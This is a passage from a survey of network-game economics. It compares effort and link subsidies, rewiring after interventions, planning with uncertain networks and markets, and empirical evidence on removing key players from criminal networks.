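Kor and colleagues let the planner set the strength of each link directly, which few planners can do. A ministry can pay laboratories to work together, but the laboratories decide how closely they collaborate. They may also collaborate more when the ministry pays only for research. Dasaratha and Shah include both responses in the network game and ask whether the planner should subsidise effort or links.

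Each player i chooses an effort aᵢ and, for every other player j, an investment hᵢⱼ in the link between them. The link's strength is the sum of the two investments, gᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ + hⱼᵢ, so either player can strengthen it alone. Without subsidies, player i's payoff is

aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − ½aᵢ² + Σⱼ sᵢⱼgᵢⱼ − ½Σⱼ fᵢⱼhᵢⱼ²

The number fᵢⱼ measures how costly it is to invest in the link. The baseline link incentive sᵢⱼ is the value of a unit of link strength when nobody takes any action. It is positive for two students who enjoy each other's company, and negative for two who would avoid each other if they never studied. Each number is the same for both players in a pair.

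The planner pays player i a subsidy tᵢ per unit of effort and σᵢⱼ per unit of strength of the link with j. Neither can be negative. The budget limits what the planner actually pays:

Σ tᵢaᵢ + Σ (σᵢⱼ + σⱼᵢ)gᵢⱼ ≤ C

where the second sum counts each pair once. Link payments depend on the link's total strength, since a ministry may see how much two laboratories collaborate but not which of them keeps the collaboration going.

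Players choose effort and investments at the same time. Their best responses are

aᵢ = bᵢ + tᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ

hᵢⱼ = (βaᵢaⱼ + sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ)/fᵢⱼ

except that a player invests nothing if the second expression is negative.

Effort spreads further when links can respond to it. For example, two players with β = 0.2, f = 1, s = 0 and standalone returns of 1 each choose an effort of 1.109, and their link has a strength of 0.49. If both players' returns rise by a small amount, each player's effort rises by 1.42 times that amount, compared with 1.11 times if the link were fixed.

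### What each subsidy achieves and costs

Suppose the planner raises σᵢⱼ by a small amount ε. Player i responds by investing ε/fᵢⱼ more in the link. As in a fixed network, the stronger link acts like a rise of βaⱼε/fᵢⱼ in i's standalone return and of βaᵢε/fᵢⱼ in j's. Raising tᵢ and tⱼ by these amounts would therefore have the same effect on everyone's effort. For any objective W that depends only on efforts, it follows that

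dW/dσᵢⱼ = (β/fᵢⱼ)(aⱼ dW/dtᵢ + aᵢ dW/dtⱼ)

A link subsidy can be very valuable when the players it connects are active. But any link subsidy has an equivalent pair of effort subsidies, so the planner should choose whichever is cheaper.

The effort subsidies pay players i and j, at rates tᵢ and tⱼ, for effort they already make. Per unit of σᵢⱼ, this costs aᵢ × βaⱼ/fᵢⱼ + aⱼ × βaᵢ/fᵢⱼ, or 2βaᵢaⱼ/fᵢⱼ.

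The link subsidy adds a payment on the existing link, whose strength is (2βaᵢaⱼ + 2sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ + σⱼᵢ)/fᵢⱼ. It also makes this link stronger by 1/fᵢⱼ than the effort subsidies would, and the planner pays the existing subsidies on that extra strength, which costs (σᵢⱼ + σⱼᵢ)/fᵢⱼ. The rest of the bill changes by the same amount either way, because all efforts and all other links end up the same. Writing P for total payments, the difference in cost is

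dP/dσᵢⱼ − (β/fᵢⱼ)(aⱼ dP/dtᵢ + aᵢ dP/dtⱼ) = 2(sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ + σⱼᵢ)/fᵢⱼ

The sign of the right-hand side determines which subsidy to use. If sᵢⱼ is zero or positive, the right-hand side is positive whenever the planner subsidises the pair's link. The planner could then lower that subsidy, raise the two effort subsidies to match, and have money left over. So under the best plan, the planner never subsidises a link whose baseline incentive is zero or positive.

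If sᵢⱼ is negative and the planner pays no link subsidy, the right-hand side is negative. The planner can then save money by lowering both players' effort subsidies and subsidising their link. So if two players both invest in their link and the planner subsidises both their efforts, the best plan must also subsidise the link. The argument doesn't apply if the planner subsidises only one player's effort, because the other's subsidy is zero and cannot be lowered.

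The planner should raise the link subsidy until the right-hand side of the formula is zero, so the two players' subsidies should add up to −sᵢⱼ. Each player dislikes the link by −sᵢⱼ, so the total subsidy offsets half of their combined reluctance.

In both cases, the players invest less in the link than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores the benefit to the other. That alone does not justify a link subsidy, because the planner would also have to pay for all the link strength that already exists. This expense is larger for two friends, whose link is stronger than their work alone would make it, and smaller for two people who dislike each other, whose link is weaker.

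The cost of forming links, fᵢⱼ, changes the size of the saving but not which subsidy is cheaper. If links are expensive to form, a subsidy strengthens them less, but the existing links it pays for are also weaker. Both effects are proportional to 1/fᵢⱼ.

### An example with two players

Suppose the two players have a baseline link incentive of −0.2 instead of 0. When each exerts an effort of 1, working together produces a spillover of 0.2 per unit of link. This exactly offsets the baseline incentive, so they start without a link. The table compares ways of spending a budget of 0.5 to raise total effort.

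| How the planner spends 0.5 | Total effort, s = 0 | Total effort, s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| Effort only | 2.79 | 2.51 |
| The link only | 2.57 | 2.38 |
| Link subsidies that add up to 0.2, the rest on effort | 2.75 | 2.55 |

When s is 0, paying only for effort is best. When s is −0.2, the planner should add link subsidies totaling 0.2, split between the players in any way that keeps both investing. The planner then spends 0.41 on effort and 0.09 on the link.

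Paying for links as well as effort is only slightly better than paying for effort alone. For two identical players, the link subsidy lowers the cost of reaching any given effort by s²/f, which is 0.04 here. If links were twice as costly to form, the best link subsidies would still add up to 0.2, but the saving would be 0.02. Paying only for the link is much worse than paying only for effort.

To apply the rule, a planner needs to know whether two people would want a connection if neither did any work. Dasaratha and Shah conclude that a school should not pay to connect students who are already socially compatible, but may want to connect students who would not otherwise mix. They do not estimate how common negative incentives are.

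### A planner who wants links

Paying for effort can help even when the planner's objective counts links instead of effort. Dasaratha and Shah simulate a planner who wants to maximise the total strength of all links. They draw standalone returns and baseline link incentives at random between 0 and 0.01, set the budget at 0.01, and compute the best plan for groups of different sizes. On average over 20 draws, a planner who pays only for links can do much worse than one who also pays for effort. More effort by one player makes every link with that player more valuable, so the players strengthen those links themselves.

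This does not happen in every network. In the two-player example with s = 0, a planner who wants the strongest possible link should pay only for the link until the budget reaches about 1.28, and for both the link and effort above that.

### When players ignore the game as they form links

Students may choose their friends without thinking about their grades. Dasaratha and Shah model this with players who first choose links based on the links' baseline value and any subsidy, then play the network game. Each player's investment in a link is therefore (sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ)/fᵢⱼ, regardless of the players' efforts.

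The relation between the benefits of the two subsidies stays the same, but the relation between their costs changes. Effort no longer adds to the link, so the planner has less existing link to pay for. The difference in cost becomes

2(sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ + σⱼᵢ − βaᵢaⱼ)/fᵢⱼ

When players are very active, the last term dominates and link subsidies are cheaper even if sᵢⱼ is positive. Dasaratha and Shah prove that the planner should spend the whole budget on links once the spectral radius of βG without subsidies is close enough to 1. They assume that the network stays well connected as the radius approaches 1, with walks of substantial weight between every two players.

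Suppose two players have a baseline link incentive of 2.45, with β = 0.2 and f = 1 as before. Their link has a strength of 4.9, and each chooses an effort of 50. Spending a budget of 0.1 on the link raises each player's effort to 62.8, while spending it on effort raises each player's effort only to 50.05. Paying for effort is expensive here because the players already exert so much.

The example also shows why the budget must shrink to zero in this limit. At a link strength of 5, effort would grow without bound. The planner can reach that strength with link subsidies totaling 0.1, which cost 0.5, so there is no best plan for a budget of 0.5 or more. The closer the original network is to the limit, the smaller the budget needed to reach it. The theorem therefore applies to a planner with very little money and a network in which small changes have very large effects.

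Further from the limit, paying for effort can still be better. For two identical players and a very small budget, link subsidies are better only if βa² > s. With β = 0.2 and f = 1, effort subsidies are better for any s between about 0.25 and 1.62. Knowing that players ignore the game when they form links is therefore not enough for a planner to choose between the two subsidies.

### What the results assume

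The argument compares small changes to the best plan, so effort and links must respond smoothly to subsidies there. This is a restriction because the game can have several equilibria. The two-player example with s = 0 and no subsidies has a second equilibrium, in which each player chooses an effort of 2.85. It is unstable, because if both players did slightly less, they would keep cutting back until they reached 1.109. Subsidies also reduce effort at this equilibrium, and paying 0.1 per unit of effort would lower each player's effort to 2.73. Dasaratha and Shah exclude such cases by assuming that the budget strictly binds, so that more money would always help.

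They also assume that efforts are complements, which leaves out firms that compete as well as collaborate. Hsieh, König and Liu (2025), in *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks*, estimate a model in which firms choose their research partners and also take business from one another. They find that subsidies for particular collaborations can be more effective than a uniform subsidy, with a welfare gain of up to five times the cost. Both policies subsidise collaboration, so this finding does not contradict Dasaratha and Shah's result, which compares subsidising collaboration with subsidising effort.

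The answer depends on the shape of link costs, not their level. Suppose s is 0, the planner pays no link subsidies yet, and investing h in a link costs an amount proportional to h^γ. A first small link subsidy then costs γ − 1 times as much as effort subsidies with the same effect. The two cost the same when γ = 2, as in the main model. When γ = 3, the link subsidy costs twice as much because the link responds little relative to its existing size. When γ = 1.5, it costs half as much, so the planner should subsidise the link even though s is not negative.

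Dasaratha and Shah give general conditions for each result. Let F(h) be the cost of investing h in a link. The planner should not subsidise links with a baseline incentive of zero or more if hF″(h) ≥ F′(h), F′ is convex, and spillovers grow at most in proportion to each player's effort. The result for negative baseline incentives holds if hF″(h) ≤ F′(h) and spillovers grow at least in proportion to effort. In both cases, the cost of effort can be any increasing, strictly convex function, so it can rise much more steeply than the cost of links.

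### How players rewire after an intervention

Players may also change their links when the planner removes someone. Suppose three identical players have f = 2, s = 0 and β = 0.2. Each chooses an effort of 1.109, and every link has a strength of 0.246. If the planner removes one player and the remaining link stays fixed, the other two lower their effort to 1.052. If they can change the link, they let it weaken to 0.219, because lower effort makes it less valuable, and they lower their effort to 1.046. Their effort therefore falls about 10% more than it would with a fixed link. Hiller found a similar effect for links that players either keep or drop.

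Rewiring can even reverse the effect of an intervention on the people it is meant to help. Sadler and Golub (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, study players who choose their effort and their partners, where each link needs the consent of both sides. An outcome is stable if nobody wants to change their effort or drop a link, and no two players both want to add one. In their model of students, player i's payoff is

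aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σ aⱼ) − ½(1 + dᵢ)aᵢ²

where the sum runs over i's partners and dᵢ is the number of partners. Hard-working partners are attractive, but a hard-working student finds each partnership more costly. Player i wants a link with j only if aᵢ is no more than 2βaⱼ. With β = 1, students therefore refuse anyone who works less than half as hard as they do.

Sadler and Golub compare three squadrons of five cadets, replacing one cadet of medium ability with one of high ability each time.

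| Standalone returns | Network | Effort of each low-ability cadet |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Everyone linked | 5.5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Everyone linked | 6 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Two separate groups | 4 |

The first replacement helps the low-ability cadets, but the second removes the last cadet who could connect them to the high-ability cadets. The high-ability cadets would choose an effort of 9 on their own, more than twice the low-ability cadets' 4, so the two groups never link. Total effort still rises from 32 to 35, so a planner who measured only effort would miss the fall in the sum of payoffs from 514 to 397.

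The split depends on the cadets starting as strangers. A fully linked network would also be stable in the third squadron, and the low-ability cadets would then choose an effort of 6.5. Sadler and Golub therefore suggest that a more coordinated attempt to bring cadets together might work. Their example is meant to explain an experiment at the US Air Force Academy that Carrell and colleagues reported in 2013, in which weaker cadets did worse after joining squadrons with more high-ability peers.

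### Links after microfinance arrived

Microfinance can change people's reasons for keeping up a relationship, though nobody designed it as a network intervention. A household that can borrow from a microfinance lender has less need to borrow from neighbours. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) measured how links changed in two parts of India.

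A microfinance lender planned to enter 75 villages in Karnataka but had reached only 43 when a crisis stopped its expansion. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed households' relationships in 2006, before the lender arrived, and again in 2012. The probability of a link between two households fell by 11% in the villages with microfinance compared with the other villages.

Households that did not borrow also lost links. Only 18.5% of households in the microfinance villages took loans. If only borrowers' links had been affected, borrowers would have had to lose 47% of them to account for the total fall, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible. They used household characteristics to predict who would borrow, then looked at links between pairs of households that were both unlikely to borrow. In villages without microfinance, 48.2% of these links survived to 2012, and in villages with it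 the survival rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. Links for advice declined as well as links for money.

The lender chose which Karnataka villages to enter, so other differences between the villages might explain the result. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also studied 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, where another lender had entered a randomly chosen half two years before the rest. In 2012, two years after all lending had stopped, households in the early half were 22% less likely to have a link. But the survey measured links only once, and the researchers estimated much of the network from answers about how many people of various kinds each household knew. Both estimates of the overall decline are imprecise, with p-values of 0.077 in Karnataka and 0.062 in Hyderabad.

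In Hyderabad, the loss of links hurt households that were unlikely to borrow, which became less able to keep their consumption steady when their income changed. Likely borrowers saw little change.

To explain why people who didn't borrow lost links to one another, Banerjee and colleagues propose that friendships depend on chance meetings, for example at a tea shop. Each person chooses how much time to spend socialising, and two people meet with a probability proportional to the product of their efforts. They must meet to keep an old friendship or start a new one. Going out is worth more when others go out too, so socialising is itself a game of strategic complements, with an equilibrium of the same form as in the network game:

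e = (I − E)⁻¹u

Here e lists the socialising efforts of each type of person, u reflects the pleasure of going out for its own sake, and E reflects the value of the friends people might meet. When the cost of socialising is high enough for the equilibrium to be unique, a fall in the value of any one kind of relationship reduces everyone's socialising and the number of links of every kind. For example, if potential borrowers stay home because they no longer need informal loans, others have less reason to go out and so meet one another less often.

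In this model, a planner could not strengthen one link without changing the others. Paying people to come to the tea shop would subsidize effort and affect links throughout the village.

The net change in the number of connections can also understate how much rewiring takes place. *Identifying Socially Disruptive Policies* (2023) re-examines two of the Karnataka villages, one with microfinance and one without. The programme reduced the average number of connections by about 1%, but it prevented at least 4.0% of connections, so it must also have created others that made up for most of the loss. Two villages are too few to give a reliable idea of the size of the effect elsewhere.

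## How far does the method extend to unknown incentives, uncertain networks and markets?

Most of the plans so far require the planner to know every player's standalone return and the strength of every link. A ministry or school rarely knows either. How much it loses as a result depends on what it does know and what it wants to achieve.

### When standalone returns are unknown

In their section on incomplete information, Galeotti and colleagues study a planner who knows only the probability distribution of standalone returns. The players learn the actual returns before they act, so they play the same game as before. If bₖ is the amount of component k in the returns, expected welfare is

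w Σₖ αₖ(E[bₖ]² + Var[bₖ])

because the expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance.

Suppose the planner can add a fixed amount yᵢ to player i's return, whatever that return turns out to be, at a total cost of Σᵢ yᵢ². This changes the means but not the variances, so the variances don't affect which plan is best. The best plan is therefore the same as if every return were known to equal its expected value. In the star with expected returns of 1, this is the same plan as before, however uncertain the returns are.

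The planner may instead be able to change the variances and correlations of the returns while the means stay fixed, for example by stabilising firms' input prices. The table shows how much shocks add to expected welfare in the star when each player's return has a variance of 0.25.

| Shocks to standalone returns | Added welfare, β = 0.2 | Added welfare, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four returns rise or fall together | 1.11 | 0.34 |
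| Independent shocks | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The hub's return moves against the leaves' | 0.34 | 1.11 |

Welfare in the investment game rises with squared actions, so this planner gains from variance. Galeotti and colleagues prove that under complements, the best plan never gives a component more variance than the one before it. Under substitutes, the order is reversed. Both orders flip for a planner who loses from variance, as in the snow-clearing game. The planner could improve any plan that broke the order by swapping the variances of two components, at the same cost.

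The swap costs nothing only under the assumption that rotating shocks from one set of directions to another doesn't change the cost. It would then be free to turn a shock that moves all four returns together into an equally large one that moves the hub's return in the opposite direction from the leaves', which seems unrealistic.

In a 2018 version of the article, Galeotti and colleagues had the planner reduce the variance of total investment. They concluded that the planner should concentrate on the first component under complements and the last under substitutes. Their argument holds for the sum of the individual firms' variances, but not for the variance of the total. In the star with β = −0.2, a shock with a variance of 1 along the first component gives total investment a variance of 2.06. Along the last component, the variance is only 0.63, because the hub and the leaves move in opposite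 directions and largely cancel out. The 2020 article uses expected welfare instead, for which the ranking does hold.

### Links that run one way

When i influences j more than j influences i, the eigenvectors of G no longer separate an intervention into independent parts. The *Supplement* instead uses the singular value decomposition of I − βG, which produces pairs of patterns, one for incentives and one for actions. Changing incentives by some amount along the first pattern of pair k changes actions along the second by that amount divided by the singular value sₖ. The rest of the method still applies, with αₖ = 1/sₖ².

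Suppose the star's hub influences the leaves but they do not influence the hub. The network's amplification then shows up in the singular values of G but not in its eigenvalues, which are all zero. With β = 0.2 and a large budget, the planner should raise the hub's return 2.06 times as much as a leaf's, and the hub's action then rises 1.46 times as much as a leaf's. If only the leaves influence the hub, the ratio is 1.46 for returns and 2.06 for actions. The planner should still raise the hub's return more than a leaf's, even though the hub influences nobody, because the leaves' influence makes the hub more active and welfare depends on squared actions.

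The *Supplement* orders singular values from largest to smallest and recommends the first component for large budgets. This is a slip, because the network most amplifies the component with the smallest singular value.

### When one person's effort harms the others

In the smoking example, the harm to others changes only the plan for the first component, as long as every player's links have the same total strength. The planner still widens existing differences between smokers, even while reducing the average. Suppose two linked friends have standalone returns of 1.5 and 0.5, with β = 0.2 and a budget of 0.25, and each unit that one friend smokes lowers the other's payoff by 1.5. A planner who minimizes total smoking lowers both returns by 0.35, which reduces the total from 2.5 to 1.62. A planner who maximizes welfare, the sum of payoffs, lowers the lighter smoker's return by 0.49 and the heavier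 smoker's by only 0.12. Total smoking is then higher, at 1.74, but welfare is −1.53 instead of −1.60. This plan follows from the assumption that heavy smokers enjoy smoking most, and a health ministry might reasonably reject it.

### Knowing only who is likely to be linked

*Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018) studies a planner who does not know the links. Each player has a type between 0 and 1, which may stand for a location or a community. A function called a graphon gives the probability of a link between any two types. The planner knows the graphon and everyone's type. The model divides the total action of a player's neighbours by the number of players, N, to keep spillovers finite as the population grows.

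With complements and a large budget, a planner who knew the network would raise returns in proportion to its first eigenvector. Parise and Ozdaglar's planner uses the graphon's own first eigenvector instead, which assigns a value to each type rather than each player. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the two rules' average welfare differs by at most an amount of order

√(log(N/δ)/N)

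so four times as many players roughly halve the gap. The theorem requires the graphon's two largest eigenvalues to differ, its link probabilities to change smoothly with type, and the budget to grow no faster than the population. The proof bounds the welfare gap by the distance between the two plans. That distance is small when the actual network is close to the graphon relative to the spectral gap.

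The theorem compares one simple rule with another, not with the best plan. A larger population does not bring the eigenvector rule closer to the best plan, because the budget and the sum of squared status quo returns grow together. The loss may still be small in practice. One of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples places players along a line, with β = 5, standalone returns of 1 and a budget of 0.01 per player. In a very large population, the graphon rule raises welfare by 22.1%, compared with 22.3% for the best plan. Splitting the budget equally raises it by 21%, so knowing the graphon helps little in this example.

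The graphon rule has a much larger advantage over an equal split when communities differ. A second example has four communities of equal size. In one of them, 80% of pairs are linked, compared with 40% or less everywhere else. The graphon rule spends about 96% of the budget on that community. In simulations it raises welfare by almost 75%, compared with 50% for an equal split. Everyone in a community receives the same treatment, so a school or council could apply the rule without mapping individual friendships.

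The players don't need to know the network either. If they know only the graphon and their own type, the equilibrium of the infinite population is also an exact equilibrium of their game. This is because each player's payoff is linear in their neighbours' total effort, so only the expected value of that total affects their choice.

The results cover dense networks with two-way links. In a dense network, a player's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population, which is rarely true of friendship networks. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) drops the assumption that the planner knows the graphon, and instead estimates it from one observed network.

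### Taxes and subsidies for competing firms

Firms that set prices also play a network game. In *Taxes and Market Power*, Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021) represent the network as a matrix D of how demand for each product responds to the price of every other. They choose units so that each product's own-price effect is −1. Their planner has no money to spend, so it must tax some products to fund subsidies on others, and it makes only small changes.

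Each eigenvector of D is a bundle of products. A tax on one bundle changes only that bundle's price, and firms pass on a share 1/(1 + |λ|) of the tax to consumers, where λ is the bundle's eigenvalue. To help consumers, a planner should tax the bundles with low pass-through, where firms bear most of the tax, and subsidise those with high pass-through.

The paper's example has three products, a computer, a video game and a word processor. Demand for each program rises when the computer becomes cheaper, but the two programs do not affect each other, so the computer is a hub with two leaves. If all three sell in equal quantities, a tax of 2 cents on the computer pays for a subsidy of 1 cent on each program. The computer's price rises by 1.80 cents and each program's falls by 1.14, so consumers gain 0.47 cents for every 2 cents of tax. If the products were unrelated, each firm would pass on half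 of its tax or subsidy, and consumers would gain nothing. Consumers gain here because a more expensive computer reduces demand for the programs, which leads their makers to cut prices further.

*Taxes and Market Power* uses the term "Pigouvian leverage" for the gain that a market's network makes possible, and finds that it is proportional to the sum of the squared spillovers between products, whether they are complements or substitutes. The gain in a particular market also depends on sales. For example, if two products have equal sales and equal spillovers, taxing one slightly to subsidise the other does not benefit consumers.

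### What noisy data can guarantee

A marketplace with 1,000 products has almost half a million pairs, and nobody can estimate every spillover well. *Robust Market Interventions* (Galeotti, Golub and colleagues, 2024), the later paper that absorbed this work, studies what a planner can achieve with noisy estimates. The planner, which might be a government or the operator of a platform such as Amazon, now has money to spend. Its budget is a target for total subsidy payments, net of any taxes. As in Dasaratha and Shah's model, the planner pays on every unit sold, including those that firms would have sold anyway.

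For small subsidies, the gain to consumers plus half the gain to producers always equals spending. A planner who does not want to harm consumers can therefore create at most two dollars of surplus per dollar spent. How close the planner comes to this limit depends on the eigenvalue of the subsidised bundle.

| Size of eigenvalue | Consumers' gain per dollar | Producers' gain per dollar | Total gain minus the dollar spent |
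|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (also a single monopolist) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

When the eigenvalue is large, the total gain barely depends on its exact value, so the planner can work with a noisy estimate. A large eigenvalue also makes the bundle easier to find. A theorem of Davis and Kahan implies that the planner can tell components apart despite errors in the data if their eigenvalues differ by much more than the size of the errors. If there are many product categories and products in different categories are complements, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of products, n, while independent errors in the estimates grow only like √n.

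*Robust Market Interventions* calls the required condition "significant structure". Some eigenvalues must grow without limit and faster than the errors, and a fixed share of sales must lie in the bundles that correspond to those eigenvalues. The planner can then spend close to its target and create almost two dollars of surplus per dollar spent, with a probability that approaches 1 as the market grows. Nearly all of this surplus goes to producers, and no household gains or loses much.

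For example, one simulation has 256 products split between two rival ecosystems, such as two games consoles with their accessories, and the planner does not know which product belongs to which. When the main eigenvalue is about 80, a typical spillover is only 0.3, while the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The planner still recovers the two groups almost perfectly, because it combines thousands of poor estimates. When the eigenvalue falls below about 16, the recovered bundle is mostly noise, and the subsidy creates almost no net surplus in the median case and often destroys some.

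Other rules can fail too. The paper constructs markets without significant structure in which no rule can reliably create noticeably more surplus than it costs. It also constructs markets with significant structure in which no rule can guarantee consumers any fixed share of spending. To help consumers directly, a planner has to subsidise bundles with high pass-through, as *Taxes and Market Power* recommends. Those bundles have small eigenvalues, which noise hides most easily. A platform could instead collect the producers' gains through fees and pass them on to consumers as rebates.

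It remains unclear how many markets meet the condition, which requires widespread complementarity. A common model of demand, which treats products as bundles of characteristics, rules this out by assumption. Using data from Pellegrino's 2021 study based on that model, Galeotti and colleagues found only small leading eigenvalues. They propose a test for other data, in which the planner designs a subsidy using one half of the data and evaluates it as if the other half were the truth. If the market has significant structure, the predicted net gain should be close to one dollar per dollar spent.

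Galeotti and colleagues suggest extending the method to public goods and teams, but note that these games may lack the symmetry it requires. The method is also harder to extend to peer effects with complements, because the eigenvalues of βG must stay below 1. The main component therefore cannot outgrow the errors as it does in a market, so the estimates themselves must become more precise.

Learning the network also costs money. One procedure in *Robust Market Interventions* would run a price experiment on a different household for every pair of products, which takes 32,640 households for 256 products. The budget covers only the subsidies, not the experiments.

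## What do data from real networks show, and do they count the costs?

Data from real networks support two basic predictions of the theory. People respond to what their contacts do, and losing a well-connected person usually lowers a group's activity more than losing someone at its edge. Most of this evidence comes from studies of crime. These studies estimate how many offences a removal prevents, but not how much more it costs to remove one offender than another, so they can't rank targets by value for money.

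### How strong are the spillovers?

Associates may behave alike without influencing one another. Offenders tend to choose partners similar to themselves, and partners often face the same police force and opportunities. To estimate β, a researcher needs something that changes one person's behaviour without directly changing their contacts' behaviour.

Lindquist and Zenou based their estimate of 0.17 on 15,205 people in Sweden whom the police suspected of committing crimes together in 2000–2002. If A and C each offend with B but never with each other, C's age or education should affect A's crimes only through B. The estimate relies on chains like this and on differences in how many co-offenders people have. The effect disappeared when they replaced the real links with random ones, or with false links between people with similar characteristics. Allowing for each person's past crimes lowered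 the estimate to 0.14.

Lindquist and Zenou excluded 37 of the networks, which contain 14% of the people, from their search for key players because an estimate of 0.17 violates the convergence condition in those networks. Their tests of targeting therefore leave out some of the networks where spillovers should be strongest.

Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues (2024) used deaths instead in *Spillovers in Criminal Networks*, which supersedes the earlier paper. Among 108,018 people suspected of co-offending in 2010–2012, 679 died. They set aside 30 deaths from assault, because a killing could be part of a conflict that also changes how much the survivors offend. They then compared survivors' offences before and after each death with those of people who had not lost anyone.

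| Distance from the person who died | Fall in suspected offences per month | Fall among people who lost only one person at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct co-offender | 0.277 (47%) | 0.215 (56%) |
| Two steps away | 0.100 (15%) | 0.046 (11%) |
| Three steps away | 0.059 (8%) | 0.013 (3%, not distinguishable from zero) |

The effect fades with distance, as the theory predicts. Removing a leaf from the star lowers the hub's effort by 0.296 and each remaining leaf's by 0.059, a fifth as much. Among people who lost only one person, the effect two steps away is also about a fifth of the direct effect.

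The estimated direct effect, however, is about three times what a spillover of 0.17 would produce. The people who died had averaged about 0.44 suspected offences a month, so a spillover of that size would have lowered each direct co-offender's monthly total by about 0.07, plus a little more through feedback. One reason for the larger fall may be that some crimes need two people. Offences committed with others fell by 94%, while solo offences fell by 31%.

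Part of the fall also results from how co-offenders are defined. Two people count as co-offenders only if the police suspected them of a joint crime in 2010–2012, before the death. Someone whose only joint offence was with the person who died would therefore appear to stop co-offending because of the death, even if they would never have offended with anyone again. The average death came in month 24 of the 36, so the definition guarantees at least one joint offence in roughly two years, or about 0.04 a month, compared with an estimated fall of 0.14 a month. The paper checks for changes before the death and reassigns deaths at random, but neither check is likely to reveal this problem. The fall in solo offences is better evidence of influence.

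### Do better-connected targets matter more?

To find out whose death matters most, Lindquist and colleagues added up the offences of everyone within three steps of each person who died. This gave 643 groups with a median size of six people. In the table, a person counts as having many co-offenders, high eigenvector centrality or many offences if they were above their own network's median on that measure.

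| Who died | Share of groups | Fall in others' offences per month | Total fall, including the dead person's own offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with many direct co-offenders | 19% | 2.97 | 3.88 |
| Someone with high eigenvector centrality | 27% | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| Someone with many offences | 70% | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| All deaths | 100% | 1.12 | 1.62 |

The number of direct co-offenders is the best guide to whom to target. The paper also ranks eigenvector centrality above the number of offences, but this holds only for the effect on other people's crime, and the two are practically equal for the total fall in crime. The comparison favours the number of co-offenders, because that category includes 19% of the dead while the category of active offenders includes 70%. A fairer test would compare equally small groups.

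Still, this is encouraging for a planner who wants a simple rule. Most of the spillover reaches direct contacts and most of the networks are small, so longer walks add little. The police can count a suspect's co-offenders from records they already have, without estimating β or computing an eigenvector.

The deaths study did not test intercentrality, the measure that theory recommends for choosing whom to remove, but Lindquist and Zenou did. They identified the key player in each network in 2000–2002 and looked at which people the police no longer suspected of co-offending in 2003–2005. They then compared the change in crime in networks where the key player had disappeared with the change in networks where another kind of player had. The table shows how much better removing the key player did when the two were different people. A person has high betweenness if they lie on many of the shortest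 paths between others.

| Alternative target | Predicted advantage of the key player | Observed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A random player | 14% | 6.4% |
| The most active player | 13% | 2.4% |
| The player with the highest betweenness | 7% | 7.3% |
| The player with the highest eigenvector centrality | 4% | 17.8% |

The key player does better in every comparison, but only the figure for betweenness is close to the prediction. The largest advantage is the one that was predicted to be the smallest.

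These disappearances are also weaker evidence than deaths. A missing player may have died, emigrated, gone to prison, given up crime or avoided suspicion. If the police imprisoned a key player and several accomplices in the same operation, the fall in crime would look like a spillover from removing the key player. Lindquist and Zenou found similar results when they counted only people who had died, emigrated or received a long prison sentence, but those estimates are much less precise.

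The key player and the most active offender were different people in 67% of networks. Across all networks, including those where they are the same person, targeting the key player beats targeting the most active offender by only 1.6%. In networks of seven or more people, the advantage is 3.2%.

### Does anyone take the place of a removed player?

The police gain little from paying to remove an offender if others quickly replace that person. In Sweden, when offenders died, the survivors did not fully replace them. The number of co-offenders recorded in the surrounding group fell by 0.90 a month, or 24%. Lindquist and colleagues call this reduction permanent, but their data cover only about a year after the average death.

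Arrests may work differently. Kor and colleagues write that during the American "war on drugs" of the 1980s and 1990s, gangs recruited new members to replace those in prison. They also write that many offenders regrouped or moved to other illegal activities after programmes in Boston and Chicago targeted central gang members. The Swedish result may not carry over to organised crime, because a drug business has a reason to fill a vacancy that two people who occasionally steal together may not have.

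The study of Swedish deaths measured no change in criminal sanctions, so it does not show that such changes alter co-offending ties, though Kor and colleagues also cite it as evidence that they do. The closest it comes is a test of whether offenders learn from one another how likely they are to be convicted. Lindquist and colleagues calculated each offender's conviction rate by dividing convictions by suspected crimes, and the average was 0.32. When a death raised the conviction rate among a survivor's remaining co-offenders, the survivor's offences fell by 0.37 a month, compared with 0.26 when a death lowered it. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but for total offences it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

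### Simulated removals in a school and a war

Researchers can also estimate a model from data and use it to simulate removals. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Who is the Key Player?* for delinquency in an American school where all 181 students took part in a survey. Students may choose friends who share traits that the survey does not record, so the characteristics of actual friends are an unreliable guide to influence. The researchers instead predicted friendships from similarities in traits such as age, sex and race, and used the characteristics of the predicted friends.

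Lee and colleagues also estimated how students form friendships to simulate how the network would change after a removal. Removing one student can change friendships throughout the school if students prefer friends with whom they share other friends, but it leaves the rest of the network unchanged if each friendship forms independently. They found that removing the key player would reduce delinquency much more than removing the most active delinquent. They define the key player only by how much the removal reduces total delinquency, which treats every removal as equally costly. They used the school to illustrate the method and did not test the prediction by removing a student.

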